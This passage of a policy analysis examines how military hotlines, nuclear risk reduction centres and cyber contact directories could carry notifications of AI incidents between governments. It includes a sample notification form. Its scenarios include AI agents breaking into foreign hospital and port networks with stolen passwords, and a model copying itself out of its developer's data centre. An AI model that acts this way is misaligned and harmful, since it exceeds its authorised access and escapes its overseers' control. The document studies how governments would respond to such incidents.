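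Analysts quoted by The Washington Times (2020) warn that the United States could lose precious minutes trying to reach Chinese leaders who have no intention of responding. In the same article, Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution notes that hacking and deepfakes make a reassuring voice on the line less trustworthy. Encrypted text with an agreed reference number would be harder to fake than a voice and would not need a minister to receive it.

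### The talks of November 2026

The U.S. and Chinese militaries now talk more than they did in 2023. Their Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 and discussed "additional channels" for managing crises (Newsroom America, *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington*, 2026). The lead officials were a Pentagon director for China policy and a senior colonel from the office that handles the Chinese military's foreign contacts. The group has missed some years, although the Pentagon calls its meetings annual. It first met in October 2020 (Defense-Aerospace, 2020), and the Chinese side counted the 2026 meeting as the fourth.

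Later that month, from 18 to 20 November, Chinese and US officers met in Shanghai under the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), which provides for regular talks on safety at sea and in the air. They reviewed how the two forces had followed their rules of behaviour for encounters between ships and aircraft, and agreed on topics for 2027, according to the Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The MMCA can't carry an urgent warning, but officers could use these talks to decide what such a warning should contain and how a drone that has lost contact with its operators should behave near foreign ships.

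The MMCA talks are as vulnerable to politics as the DTL. Sim reports in *China, US militaries hold fresh talks to manage risks* that the talks stopped in 2022 because of American contacts with Taiwan and resumed only in April 2024.

The crisis communications memorandum promised at the September summit could formally extend these links to AI incidents. The militaries agreed to sign it as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Kommersant's *SCMP*, relaying a South China Morning Post report, says Beijing is keen but the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagree over how much the document should cover. In December The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* still described progress as slow. The two governments have not published a draft, and the press accounts do not mention AI. Since the scope is still open, American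 negotiators could ask for a clause on malfunctioning uncrewed systems. The memorandum would then be an added protocol for at least some military AI incidents.

### The Indian and Pakistani operations directors

India and Pakistan used a military hotline to stop a battle, though they trust each other no more than the United States and China do. The hotline connects the two armies' directors general of military operations, who oversee operations from headquarters. Staff in the two offices have long spoken every week about routine border matters.

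In May 2025 the two countries fought for four days with missiles, drones and artillery. On 10 May the Pakistani director called his Indian counterpart at 15:35 Indian time, and they agreed to stop all firing on land, at sea and in the air from 17:00, 85 minutes later. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, announced the call and the agreement that evening. Within hours each side accused the other of violations, but the ceasefire then held.

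American officials had also been pressing both governments to stop fighting. President Trump claimed credit for the ceasefire, while India insisted that the two armies had settled it directly. The hotline did not prevent the fighting either. The Indian director, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, said the day after the call that he had tried to reach his counterpart after India's first strikes to explain them, but that the Pakistani side had turned him down. The officers and the weekly calls were the same both times, but by 10 May both governments wanted to stop, so shared interest probably made the biggest difference.

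The directors could move so quickly once their governments were willing because their staffs knew each other's procedures from the weekly calls, and each director could pass an order to the forces that were firing. The DTL's routine calls have been greetings and equipment tests, which give officers no practice with incidents. The DTL also connects people with unequal authority. The American defence secretary is in the chain of command, but the Jamestown Foundation noted in 2024 that China's defence minister, Dong Jun, did not sit on the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and had no real decision-making power.

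China can answer quickly when a hotline connects officers close to the problem. It has at least six hotlines with India along their disputed border, linking battalion and brigade commanders who can talk as soon as trouble starts. The Jamestown Foundation says these are the only Chinese hotlines that work without the 48-hour procedure, but that they are improvised and lack formal protocols.

The nearest American equivalent would be a line between the US Indo-Pacific Command and a Chinese theatre command, which directs forces in one region. The two sides have held occasional talks at this level but had no standing hotline when the Jamestown Foundation wrote about them. Lyle Morris, a former Pentagon official, said in Semafor's *US set to discuss a new military communications channel with Beijing* that such a line would be worth having even if the American commander only described what he saw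 and the Chinese side replied "copy, confirm receipt". That reply would be most of what is needed if a drone malfunctioned.

### Military AI and civilian AI

For military AI in the physical world, these links are the right place to start. They reach the people who decide whether to fire, and both forces already have rules for encounters at sea and in the air. Ruhl mentions that a US commission on AI went further and recommended an agreement on autonomous incidents modelled on the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. Godek and Elmgren would also adapt the DTL and the MMCA for such cases. Experts cited by Kommersant complain that mechanisms like the MMCA suit only tactical incidents, such as accidental collisions. A stray drone is a tactical incident, so by their account these mechanisms would suit it.

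The people nearest the drone should not wait for the DTL, because ships can hail each other on international radio frequencies. A captain who hears that a drone is out of control may hold fire while the ministries are still exchanging requests. The ministries would then use the DTL to tell senior commanders the same thing and keep them from mistaking a local accident for the start of an operation.

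An AI fault in nuclear warning or command is harder to handle by hotline. The leaders' hotline reaches the right people, but no published case shows it connecting Washington and Beijing within minutes during a crisis. Regular tests of a text message with an automatic receipt would show whether the line works that fast, but not whether the leaders would believe what they read.

The same links have serious drawbacks for incidents involving civilian AI. A military duty officer may not understand what a stolen credential or a copied model means, and has no authority over the company that could switch the model off. Washington and Moscow addressed a similar problem with computer attacks in 2013 by setting up a separate voice line for cyber officials. An urgent call from the Pentagon may also cause alarm. If American generals called about an AI agent in a Chinese bank, their counterparts would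 ask why the military was involved, and might suspect a cyber operation before hearing the explanation. When an accident is serious enough to involve leaders, their hotline can carry a short message while the technical details go to civilian staff over another line.

The argument about political quarrels is less clear-cut. The suspension of the MMCA talks supports Karson and Koh's case for a civilian host, but after Pelosi's visit in August 2022 Beijing also suspended civilian cooperation, including climate talks and work against drug trafficking. Washington has also interrupted civilian contact, cancelling a visit to Beijing by Secretary of State Antony Blinken over the balloon. Freeman and McFarland recount that in 2014 China withdrew from a joint working group on cybersecurity when the United States indicted Chinese hackers with alleged military ties, yet the two countries still concluded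 two agreements on military safety that year.

In 2014 Beijing cut the talks closest to the dispute but kept negotiating about ships and aircraft. In 2022 it cut military and civilian ties together. A civilian AI line might therefore outlast the DTL in a mild dispute over Taiwan, but in a dispute over chips or copied models, Beijing would be more likely to cut the AI line than the DTL.

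## Whether nuclear risk reduction centres can carry AI incidents

Calls on leader and military hotlines often fail because a senior official has to agree to talk. A nuclear risk reduction centre (NRRC) needs only a duty officer at each end and a form the two governments agreed on beforehand, so Gottemoeller and Zhukov call its notifications "in essence preauthorized". If the agreed forms included one for AI, an officer in Washington could tell Moscow about a runaway system even during a political quarrel. Beijing would be harder to notify this way because it may have no centre to receive the message.

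### How a centre handles a message

On 15 September 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to set up nuclear risk reduction centres, and the two centres began work the following April. The American one is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the defence ministry.

Governments agree which events need a notification, and what it must contain, long before anyone sends one. The U.S.-Soviet agreement on the centres, published by the U.S. State Department as *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, began with two kinds of missile launch notice and lets the governments add others as they conclude new agreements. Under one of these, from 1988, a launch notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact at least 24 hours ahead, according to PNND's *Agreement Between the United States and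 the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, a summary by a network of parliamentarians.

Before a launch, the watch officer in Washington prepares the notice in English and sends it over an encrypted link. Staff in Moscow write their notices in Russian. The centres first used fax machines and had moved to email with attachments by 2016. The 1987 agreement also gave the operators a typed side channel, called an orderwire, for confirming that a message has arrived in readable form.

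The officer who receives a notice translates it and passes it to the agency that needs it. A failure to pass on a notice caused one of the worst nuclear scares since the Cold War. In 1995 Norwegian scientists told the Russian foreign ministry that they were about to launch a weather research rocket. The notice never reached the staff of Russia's early warning system, who detected the launch, and President Boris Yeltsin put his strategic forces on high alert. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think Russia's nuclear risk reduction centre would have delivered the notice to the right people. That seems likely for a rocket, since the centre is in the defence ministry, but the defence ministry would be a poor place to send news of an incident involving a software agent in a hospital.

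Foreign Service officers, civil servants and technicians run the American centre round the clock, according to the U.S. State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012). Karson and Koh explain that its director is a State Department official and the deputy is an active-duty senior military officer, traditionally from the Air Force. Kimball reported in *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices* (2025) that the centre belonged to the department's arms control bureau, which the department planned to merge with its nonproliferation bureau.

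The agreement also lets either side send messages that no treaty requires, as "a display of good will". When American forces went on alert on 11 September 2001, the Pentagon's own link to the Russian military was down, so Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the NRRC to tell Moscow that Russia was not the reason for the alert. The United States and Russia could use the same clause to explain an AI incident without amending the agreement. But the clause does not require them to do so, and according to the State Department's commentary, the centres were never meant to manage a crisis.

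### What the centres still carry

Operators in Washington and Moscow test the line by contacting each other every two hours, and the American centre also handles many real messages. By the end of 1988 it had exchanged 1,800 treaty messages with Moscow, almost all about a single treaty on intermediate-range missiles. In 2022 it exchanged nearly 5,000 messages with all its partners, according to figures its director, Jody Daniel, gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov. About 2,070 of these came under New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons, and most of the rest concerned conventional forces in Europe.

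The link between the two centres has survived a very bad period in US-Russian relations. Russia suspended New START in February 2023, but Washington kept sending notifications under the treaty until June, and both governments promised to continue their launch notices. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

The launch notices have their own legal basis in the 1988 agreement. Notices of major exercises have theirs in an agreement of unlimited duration, under which each side sends them through the centres 14 days ahead (Nonproarchive, *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises*, 1990). The American centre also handles notices about chemical weapons and international cyber incidents (Gamberini, *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NNRRC)*, 2024). It is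 less clear how reliably the launch notices have continued since February. TASS quotes a Russian commentator, Korotchenko, who argues that the two countries must keep sending them, so he at least does not assume they will continue.

Between 2017 and 2022 the American centre handled about 33,000 messages, of which only 26 concerned cyber incidents, counting exchanges with both Russia and members of the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe (OSCE). An AI form might be used as rarely. Staff would still know how to send a message, but they would have little practice in understanding one about AI.

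### The cyber measures of 2013

The closest precedent for adding AI incidents to the centres' work is a set of US–Russian measures on computer incidents, which Presidents Obama and Putin announced in June 2013 after two years of talks. The presidents used three levels of contact at once, according to the White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security*.

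The US and Russian CERTs would regularly exchange technical details of malicious software that seemed to come from the other's territory. For incidents of national concern, either government could send a formal inquiry through the NRRCs, which were already staffed at all hours. The presidents said in a joint statement that this was for "urgent communications that can reduce the risk of misperception, escalation and conflict" (The White House, 2013). For a crisis, they authorised a secure voice line between the US Cybersecurity Coordinator and the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council. The two governments built this line into the existing hotline system so that officials would not have to improvise a connection if the leaders needed to talk.

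This arrangement would suit civilian AI incidents quite well. Suppose an American company's AI agent got into the computers of a Russian power company. Engineers at the two countries' CERTs could compare addresses and log files. If Russian officials began to suspect an attack, they could use the NRRCs to ask Washington formally what was going on, and Washington could answer in writing. The two senior cyber officials would speak only if the power failed or somebody threatened to retaliate. No level would have to wait for the one above it, so engineers could start work while their governments were still deciding what to say.

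But the White House fact sheet gives no rule for moving an incident from one level to the next. Without one, CERT staff might hold a serious incident for days because it looked technical, or both governments might take it straight to their leaders and leave the engineers out. An AI version would need a rule that anyone could apply quickly. For example, an incident could move up to the NRRCs as soon as either side suspected a deliberate attack or an essential service shut down because of it.

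### The election message of October 2016

On 31 October 2016, eight days before the American presidential election, the Obama administration used the NRRC route to confront Russia over hacking. Officials said they had never used the cyber line before, according to The Independent. This was at least Washington's third warning that autumn. Obama had raised the matter with Putin in person in September, and on 7 October his national security adviser, Susan Rice, had given the Russian ambassador a written message.

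Accounts of the new message differ on its subject. The Senate Intelligence Committee reports that the message alluded to the US government's public statement of 7 October, which blamed Russia, and to the scanning of state election systems. A White House statement quoted by Election Law Blog mentions only the election systems. According to Fox Business' *Russian official offers to unveil correspondence with US*, Nikolai Murashov, a deputy head of Russia's national centre for computer incidents, remembered a request about the hacking of the Democratic National Committee.

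In its message, Washington also warned that "international law, including the law for armed conflict, applies to actions in cyberspace", according to NBC Philadelphia. The sender used a template for crisis communication, according to a newspaper column that VOA's *Kremlin* cites. But a senior intelligence official called the message "muddled" because it drew no bright line and gave no clear warning of the consequences, according to an NBC report that emptywheel's *One Day after Senior Intelligence Official Leaks Details of Red Phone Call* (2016) reproduces.

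The Senate committee knew of eight messages in the exchange, four from each side, and three of the eight had substance. In one of those three, Washington supplied more technical information. Moscow denied any connection with the hacking and said it had been a victim of some of the same activity. Murashov said his agency had given specific answers, but the American official called the Russian response non-committal.

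So the message arrived and somebody replied. If Murashov's account is right, specialists also handled it, and the message passed from the Russian defence ministry, where the NRRC link ends, to his centre in the FSB, the security service. That transfer between agencies is the step that failed with the Norwegian rocket, and the one an AI notification would depend on most.

Nobody can tell from this one use whether the message changed what Russia did. Washington had already given similar warnings by other routes, and the Obama administration thought it had delivered its message at the two presidents' meeting in September. The exchange is also a poor test of how a government would respond to an accident report. In 2016 the United States accused Russia of a deliberate operation, and US prosecutors later charged 12 Russian military intelligence officers with hacking. Russia's most likely answer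 was a denial, whichever link carried the message. A government that reports its own AI accident is admitting a fault, so the receiver has more reason to listen.

Rice saw the use of the line as a response to frequent Russian complaints that Washington was not using official channels, not as an escalation. James Stavridis, a retired admiral who had been NATO's top commander, called it "a dramatic step". Any message may look dramatic on a line that governments rarely use, which is a good reason to send minor AI notifications over it too.

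Confidentiality was another weakness. The 1987 agreement makes messages confidential unless both sides agree otherwise, yet American officials described this one to journalists within weeks. The Moscow Times' *Russia Is Ready to Publish Correspondence on Alleged U.S. Election 'Interference'* (2018) also reported that two years later Russia offered to publish the whole correspondence if Washington agreed. An AI company that feared similar leaks would want to keep its name and technical details out of the first message.

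### A sample AI notification

Karson and Koh suggest that the United States and China could draw on existing systems for recording AI incidents, such as the OECD's Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents and the AI Incident Database, to write a shared template. Researchers use these mainly to compare incidents afterwards, whereas a duty officer handling an incident in progress needs something much shorter.

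The form below has six fields, filled in for an invented case in which an American company's AI agent has entered hospital computers abroad.

| Field | Sample entry | Would it reveal secrets? |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Began about 22:15 UTC on 4 March; we learned of it at 02:50 on 5 March | Rarely, but for a military system the second time could show how closely the sender monitors it |
| System | Civilian software agent built on a commercial AI model | No, if the sender gives only the type; the company may not want its name included |
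| Effect | The agent used stolen passwords to enter appointment servers at two hospitals in your country; we do not know whether it changed any records | No, if the facts come from the company's logs; yes, if they come from spying on the hospitals' network |
| Present status | The company stopped the agent at 03:10; copies may still be running | No, though it may embarrass the sender |
| Help requested | Please disconnect the two servers, keep their logs and tell us if the activity continues | No, if the sender leaves out details of unrepaired flaws |
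| Contact | AI duty officer, with a direct telephone number; available until 12:00 UTC | No |

A reference number would go at the top. The same form would work for a military drone, with "uncrewed surface vessel, unarmed" in the "system" field and its last known position in the "effect" field. The other side can probably see the vessel, so the sender would reveal little by confirming what it is and saying that nobody is controlling it.

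The effect field is the hardest to fill. A government that knew about the hospitals only because it was already inside their network would not want to reveal that access. It could still give the time, the type of system and a contact, and write "may affect hospital computers in your country". That is vague, but it would be enough for the hospitals' engineers to start looking.

A government planning a missile test knows the date and target area before it sends a launch notice. After an AI incident, the sender may know almost nothing, and some of what it believes may be wrong. The rules would therefore have to accept "unknown" in any field, let the sender correct earlier entries without penalty, and authorise the duty officer in advance to send an incomplete form. Governments may resist this, since a message admitting that an American company's software broke into a hospital could later be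 used in a lawsuit. But if a legal department has to clear each message first, the NRRC loses its main advantage over a hotline.

### Strengths and weaknesses for AI

The United States and Russia could easily add AI incidents because they already have the staff, the encrypted link and an agreement that lets them add new kinds of notification. Gottemoeller and Zhukov also describe how a centre can handle a message outside its normal business. The system flags the message as special, which triggers urgent contacts within the receiving government. Such a message would be well suited to reporting an AI fault in a warning or command system, provided that the sender discovered the fault in time.

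The politics are much less favourable. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, says dialogue with Washington on strategic stability is closed and can resume only if Washington significantly changes its position, according to IntelliNews' *Moscow has closed the Ukraine ceasefire dialogue with the US*. Adding a new AI form would require negotiations that neither side seems keen to start. Until then, the two governments could use the goodwill clause or, if the AI incident involved computer intrusion, the 2013 cyber measures.

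It is also uncertain how quickly the centres could pass on a warning. A written message in a fixed format leaves less room for misunderstanding than a hurried call between interpreters, but someone has to prepare it, translate it and find the right reader. Gottemoeller and Zhukov propose measuring how long the centres take to translate and pass on routine messages, but give no figures. An hour's delay might be tolerable when an AI agent is inside a foreign network, but not when a drone is approaching a warship.

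Watch officers specialise in arms control notices, and a message about stolen model weights might mean little to them. They need to know whom to call about such a message, but they do not need to be AI experts themselves, since the Russian answers in 2016 seem to have come from cyber specialists elsewhere in the government. A short list of AI experts on call, with a practice message every few weeks, would solve much of this problem, at least on the American side.

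The absence of a Chinese counterpart is harder to fix. In 2023 Gottemoeller and Zhukov found it unclear whether China had a comparable institution, and no later public source shows that it has set one up. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*, a 2020 description by the U.S. State Department, lists Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as the only individual countries among the centre's partners. The centre's watch officers worked in six languages, none of them Chinese. Judging by public sources, Washington has no such link to Beijing, and its centre would need Chinese speakers to run one.

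China has experience exchanging military notifications. Under agreements from 1996 and 1997, it exchanges information with Russia and three Central Asian states about forces and exercises near their shared borders, and the Russian NRRC handles notifications for the other side. China and Russia also notify each other of ballistic missile launches. Some office in Beijing must already read and write such messages, and American negotiators could ask which one before proposing a new centre.

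It would be wise to leave the word "nuclear" out of the proposal. Talks between senior American and Chinese officials on nuclear weapons in November 2023 had no lasting follow-up, and in February 2026 China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said that his country would not join nuclear disarmament negotiations at this stage. Officials in Beijing might see a nuclear centre as the first step towards disarmament, even if it were used for unrelated notices, such as one about a hospital's computers. The United States already softened the name of its own centre in 2021, to the National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center.

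Gottemoeller and Zhukov would like Britain, France and China to set up centres too, so that the five recognised nuclear powers could exchange launch notices. They admit that China would need persuading, because its government is not used to routine messages being exchanged without supervision from above. But they also cite a 2023 Chinese paper which insists that preventing crises should come before controlling them. Routine notices fit that principle better than a hotline, which Chinese leaders suspect encourages the United States to take risks.

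### An AI risk reduction centre

If the nuclear label is the obstacle, the two governments could copy the design under another name. Karson and Koh suggest an AI Risk Reduction Center with a director from the State Department. The deputy, who would replace the NRRC's military officer, would come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main contact with developers of the most advanced AI. CAISI already has agreements with major American laboratories to evaluate their models before release. Its staff would therefore know whom to call when a foreign government asked whether an agent was American, a question that went unanswered for days after the attack on Hugging Face.

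A separate AI centre would supply the expert readers that the NRRC lacks, but regular use would be harder to reproduce. The American NRRC was busy from its first year because the treaty on intermediate-range missiles required a constant flow of notifications, and no AI treaty does the same. If AI messages were as frequent as the cyber messages, the centre would handle about four a year. Staffing even one desk day and night takes at least five people, who would spend most of their time waiting.

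Written notifications of minor incidents would create some traffic. Tests every two hours would take little effort, and the annual meeting that the 1987 agreement requires would let staff discuss confusing messages in person. Even so, a separate building with its own AI watch officers would be hard to justify. The American side could start with an AI desk inside the existing centre. The centre's watch officers would receive the messages and pass them to a CAISI expert on call.

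Using the existing nuclear risk reduction centres for AI incidents would save time, since the centres themselves took almost two and a half years to set up. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to explore the idea in November 1985, and the centres opened in April 1988. Senators Nunn and Warner had wanted them to help manage crises and host discussions of nuclear doctrine. The Soviet negotiators insisted on a strictly nuclear role, according to CIA reports that Gottemoeller and Zhukov cite, and the governments settled for an exchange of notifications. The centres later took on chemical weapons, conventional forces and cyber incidents. An AI centre could also start small, with one form and no obligation to discuss blame.

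## Whether cyber hotlines and contact directories can carry AI incidents

Cybersecurity staff were the first to deal with the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal, because both incidents were computer intrusions. An engineer can block an intruder's address or cancel a stolen password without knowing that the intruder is an AI agent. Many governments already employ people to warn foreign colleagues about intrusions, but few employ anyone to warn them about AI. Cyber links are therefore the best existing option for many AI incidents. They are less useful when there has been no intrusion, and the people who answer them have long experience of foreign governments' denials.

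### Three layers of contact

Governments can deal with each other at three levels over cyber incidents. The United States and Russia provided for all three in their 2013 measures, but other pairs of states may have only one or two.

| Layer | Who talks | What they can decide | What they must leave to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | CERT engineers | Which addresses to block, which log files to share, which network owners to warn | Whether to treat the incident as hostile |
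| Diplomatic | Foreign ministry officials who handle cyber affairs | Whether to ask another government for an explanation or for formal help | Technical checks; any retaliation |
| Senior hotline | National cyber coordinators, security advisers or ministers | Whether to hold back a response and which agencies must cooperate | Technical checks |

Suppose a Canadian company's AI agent gets into a Chilean power company's billing system. Engineers at the two countries' CERTs might trace it and lock it out in a night, but they could not promise that the Canadian government was not involved. A diplomat could give that assurance, and a minister's would carry more weight, but both would rely on what the engineers and the company told them.

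Many CERTs already know each other. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, told the UN in July 2026 that it had 31 member teams in Mexico alone. Germany's delegate called such links "practical and tested channels", according to the UN's *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, a transcript of talks on 23 July.

A senior-level hotline linking many countries has been harder to establish. According to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG 2021-2025*, in early UN talks on cyber contacts, Ghana wanted a multilateral cyber hotline for crises and Colombia asked for a 24-hour platform. The governments settled for a directory of technical and diplomatic contacts.

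### The UN directory

The Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory reaches far more governments than any hotline. *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026) traces it to 2013, when a UN group of experts first mentioned national contacts for managing cyber crises. Governments agreed in 2022 to set up the directory and opened it on 9 May 2024 with contacts from 92 states. Digital Watch reported 116 states and nearly 300 individual contacts after a test that December. Russia's delegate put the number at 125 states in July 2026, so about a third of the UN's 193 members had not joined. Two of them, Nauru and Kiribati, told the UN that week that they were preparing to do so.

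States name diplomatic and technical contacts. Germany's diplomatic contact is its Federal Foreign Office, and its technical contact is its national cybersecurity agency. Botswana has also named both kinds. If an engineer there found an unknown AI agent in a hospital network and traced the traffic to Germany, she could look up the German agency and write to it, while her foreign ministry could write to the Federal Foreign Office.

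Neither German office would have to answer a message. The draft rules in the UN's *Letter from OEWG Chair 28 February 2023* (2023), from the chair of the working group that created the directory, let each state decide how to respond. Germany still wants to keep such measures out of "the field of expectations, or even obligations", its delegate told the UN in July.

The UN's Office for Disarmament Affairs checks the entries by emailing the contacts and asking them to confirm receipt within 24 hours. It ran the first of these "ping tests" in June 2024, and the draft rules planned for one every six months. A reply shows that somebody reads the inbox at least once a day, a much weaker check than the tests Washington and Moscow run on their link every two hours.

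The UN has called the tests a success but has not made the response rates widely known. In July 2026 the Dominican Republic's delegate asked the UN to share them, because they would show how committed each government was. Russia's delegate wanted states to hear the results so they could deal with "dead contacts". Russia also complained that some governments had listed organisations or individuals with no authority to cooperate on incidents, and that some technical contacts were not continuously available. Such a contact might pass a ping test but be unable to help with an incident at night.

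An exercise tests the contacts better than an email does, because they have to act on the message. The Office for Disarmament Affairs and two other UN bodies ran the first exercise in March 2025. Canada's delegate expected a second in the autumn of 2026.

Governments have not agreed on a standard message. The UN secretariat circulated an example in March 2025, but Russia says there was too little time to discuss it properly before the working group finished that summer. Russia considers the example a reasonable basis for diplomats, while engineers would need more precise technical data. Thailand would like it to show how urgent and confidential a message is. Côte d'Ivoire worries about forms that slow people down in an emergency, and Singapore would rather let states use the directory flexibly before adding more templates and procedures.

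These questions now belong to the Global Mechanism, a permanent UN forum on the security of information and communications technology. The General Assembly created it by resolution 80/16, and El Salvador's ambassador, Egriselda López, was elected to chair it for 2026 and 2027, according to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*. It held its first substantive session in July 2026 and scheduled meetings of its thematic groups for December. Because the forum is permanent, its work on the directory has no end date. But EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* points out that it has also inherited the old divisions between governments. Russia wants all states to make decisions about the directory by consensus, which would let any one of them block the addition of an AI field to the form.

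Even the directory's supporters see limits to it. The EU told the UN that it is useful where governments have no other means of contact and should not replace the ones they have. The Dominican delegate said that when ransomware hit essential public services in a country in her region a few years ago, what mattered was direct technical cooperation between states. Contact directories and similar measures had built some of the trust behind that cooperation, but her country sees them as tools of preventive diplomacy that do not necessarily work in real time.

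For AI incidents, the directory would be most useful between governments that rarely speak. If an AI agent built in one small country got into computers in another, the two governments might have no other way to contact each other. The United States and China already have several lines to each other and would need the directory mainly to reach third countries.

### The OSCE network

The OSCE has a smaller, older network. Its 57 states include the United States and Russia but not China. They adopted 16 non-binding measures to reduce the risk of conflict over computer incidents, 11 in 2013 and five in 2016, according to OSCE's *Our mandate on cyber/ICT security*. Under the eighth measure, each state names a national contact. Szilvia Tóth, an OSCE cybersecurity officer, told a meeting of the contacts that 98% of the states, or all but one, had named at least one policy or technical contact.

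In November 2016, the OSCE secretariat first checked whether the contacts would respond, and it still runs regular checks. The contacts also hold annual meetings, visit each other's countries and attend online sessions with experts. Tóth called the network "a living community" and said it was more than a virtual phonebook. But in its project description, *Strengthening the Work of the Confidence-Building Measure 8 Point of Contact*, the OSCE sees "significant untapped potential" in the network and still aims to turn a directory into an active community. Ten years after the first check, governments have signed up, and the problem is now getting them to use the network.

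Russia and Ukraine both belong to the network, and its checks have continued during the war between them. *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*, a study by the European think tank interface, describes regional groups as valuable for dialogue, partly because they often bring together neighbours with strained relations. A contact list can survive a conflict more easily than a hotline between ministers, because leaving a name on it requires no political decision. Moscow and Kyiv might still not believe messages they received through the network.

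The OSCE's ninth measure would help with AI directly. OSCE states had no shared cyber terms, so they agreed to exchange lists of their national terms, with definitions, and to work towards a common glossary later (OSCE text of the measures). Dominioni reports that a proposal for a shared glossary failed at the UN because opponents expected the work to take too long and come to nothing. The United States and China could exchange lists of AI terms within weeks, which would help duty officers understand what the other side means by "AI incident" even without a shared glossary.

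### The US–China cybercrime hotline

Presidents Obama and Xi promised a cyber hotline at their Washington summit in September 2015, as part of a new ministerial dialogue on cybercrime. The US attorney general and the secretary of homeland security led the American side. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police, led the Chinese side, and the Ministry of State Security, the justice ministry and the internet regulator took part. According to the White House's summary of the summit, the hotline was for escalating problems with either side's responses to the other's requests for information or help. Officials would therefore have used it mainly to chase answers about cases already open, rather than to give a first warning about an AI agent.

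The line opened in August 2016, eleven months after the promise. By the end of that year, the two sides had held three rounds of the dialogue. The Trump administration turned it into a dialogue on law enforcement and cybersecurity, and the two sides met again in October 2017. They said they would keep the hotline for urgent problems arising from significant cyber incidents. The dialogue then lapsed.

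Neither government announced that it had closed the hotline, and neither has published an example of using it in an emergency. Relations between the ministries worsened. In December 2018 the US Justice Department, which had helped lead the dialogue, charged two Chinese men with hacking companies around the world in association with the Ministry of State Security. That ministry had taken part in the dialogue on the Chinese side.

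The 2016 hotline had no meetings of its own, so once the ministers stopped meeting, nobody had a fixed date to review how it was working or replace officials who had moved on. An AI protocol needs its own schedule of tests and a named office on each side that must keep answering even if the ministers stop meeting. Anyone planning to send AI warnings over the 2016 line should first call it to check that it still works.

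### Which AI incidents suit cyber contacts

Cyber contacts work best when an AI agent has entered foreign computers. The victim's CERT can send addresses, times and file names to the CERT in the country where the agent seems to come from, which can ask AI companies whether they recognise them. If an agent has entered systems in several countries, one government can use the UN directory to write to dozens of others in an afternoon, which no bilateral hotline allows. Cyber contacts suit a cyberattack by criminals using AI equally well, but not a biological plot, because a CERT has no special route to health authorities.

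These contacts are much less useful when a laboratory loses control of a model that has not yet broken into anything. If an American developer found that a model had copied itself out of the company's data centre to an unknown location, American engineers could ask their foreign counterparts to look out for it. But they would have to say what to look for, such as the addresses the copy contacts or the accounts it uses to rent computers. Few CERTs have authority over data centres and AI companies, so until the developer could supply those details, the warning would be more useful to officials who have that authority.

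Theft of model weights usually begins with an intrusion, so a CERT may well investigate how the thieves got in, but recovering the file is police work. At the UN, Vanuatu's delegate mentioned another channel, the round-the-clock network under the UN Convention against Cybercrime. That network serves criminal investigators and would suit the recovery work better than the UN directory.

A cyber link is hardly the right channel for a malfunctioning drone. If hackers have taken it over, engineers can later exchange evidence of how, but nearby crews need to hear from a navy.

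### Telling an accident from an attack

The offices that would report an AI accident also accuse each other of hacking, or work closely with offices that do. Suppose the American CERT tells its Chinese counterpart that an American company's AI agent has entered a Chinese port's network by accident. The Chinese engineers find in their logs that the intruder stole passwords and deleted its traces. State hackers also do this, and a government whose hackers were caught would have good reason to send the same message.

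Governments also disagree about whether states that use a contact link should refrain from blaming each other publicly. Russia's delegate described the UN directory as an alternative to what Russia calls unsubstantiated political attributions. Britain's delegate told the UN that a government may choose not to use the directory if an intrusion is clearly part of a deliberate state campaign, and that the directory does not affect a government's right to blame another state. Tonga's delegate counted public blame as a success. After an attack on the country's health system in 2025, Tonga's existing relationships brought it quick help and then a joint public attribution with Australia and New Zealand. A government that reports an AI accident therefore has to consider that another state may later use its message to accuse it.

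Existing disputes between states can also undermine these contacts before they carry any AI message. Germany told the UN that its technical contact had confirmed receipt of another state's request and suggested involving a second authority. The other state, which Germany did not name, kept sending the identical request. At the same meeting, Russia complained that some governments ignore its requests for political reasons, especially governments that accuse others of cyberattacks. These may be two accounts of the same exchange. Either way, an official who keeps receiving the same message is likely to be slow to open the next one, even if it concerns an AI agent in a hospital.

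The sender can make an accident easier to believe by revealing what a spy would want to keep secret. In the Chinese port case, the American message could list the stolen passwords, the weak points the agent used to get in and every address it worked from. Chinese engineers could block all of these within hours, and a real spying operation would lose its access. The developer's records would also help if they showed that the same agent had strayed into systems in Canada or the United States. An offer to switch the agent off at a stated time is weaker evidence. If the activity stops on schedule, that shows only that the Americans control the agent, which would also be true in an attack. None of this is proof, since a government might sacrifice one operation to protect another.

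Messages sent over a separate AI line would meet the same suspicion. The port's logs would look the same whichever ministry delivered the explanation, and an AI office in Beijing would probably ask the same cyber specialists to check it. Those specialists might trust the message less if it came from people they had never dealt with. Nauru's delegate told the UN that in the Pacific, trust between technical teams grows through routine contact long before a crisis makes it necessary. A new line would start without a record of past accusations, but only until the first disputed incident.

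### What an added protocol would need

Two governments could adapt their cyber contacts to AI with a short protocol, without waiting for the UN. However, a form that many countries used would be better than one used only by those two.

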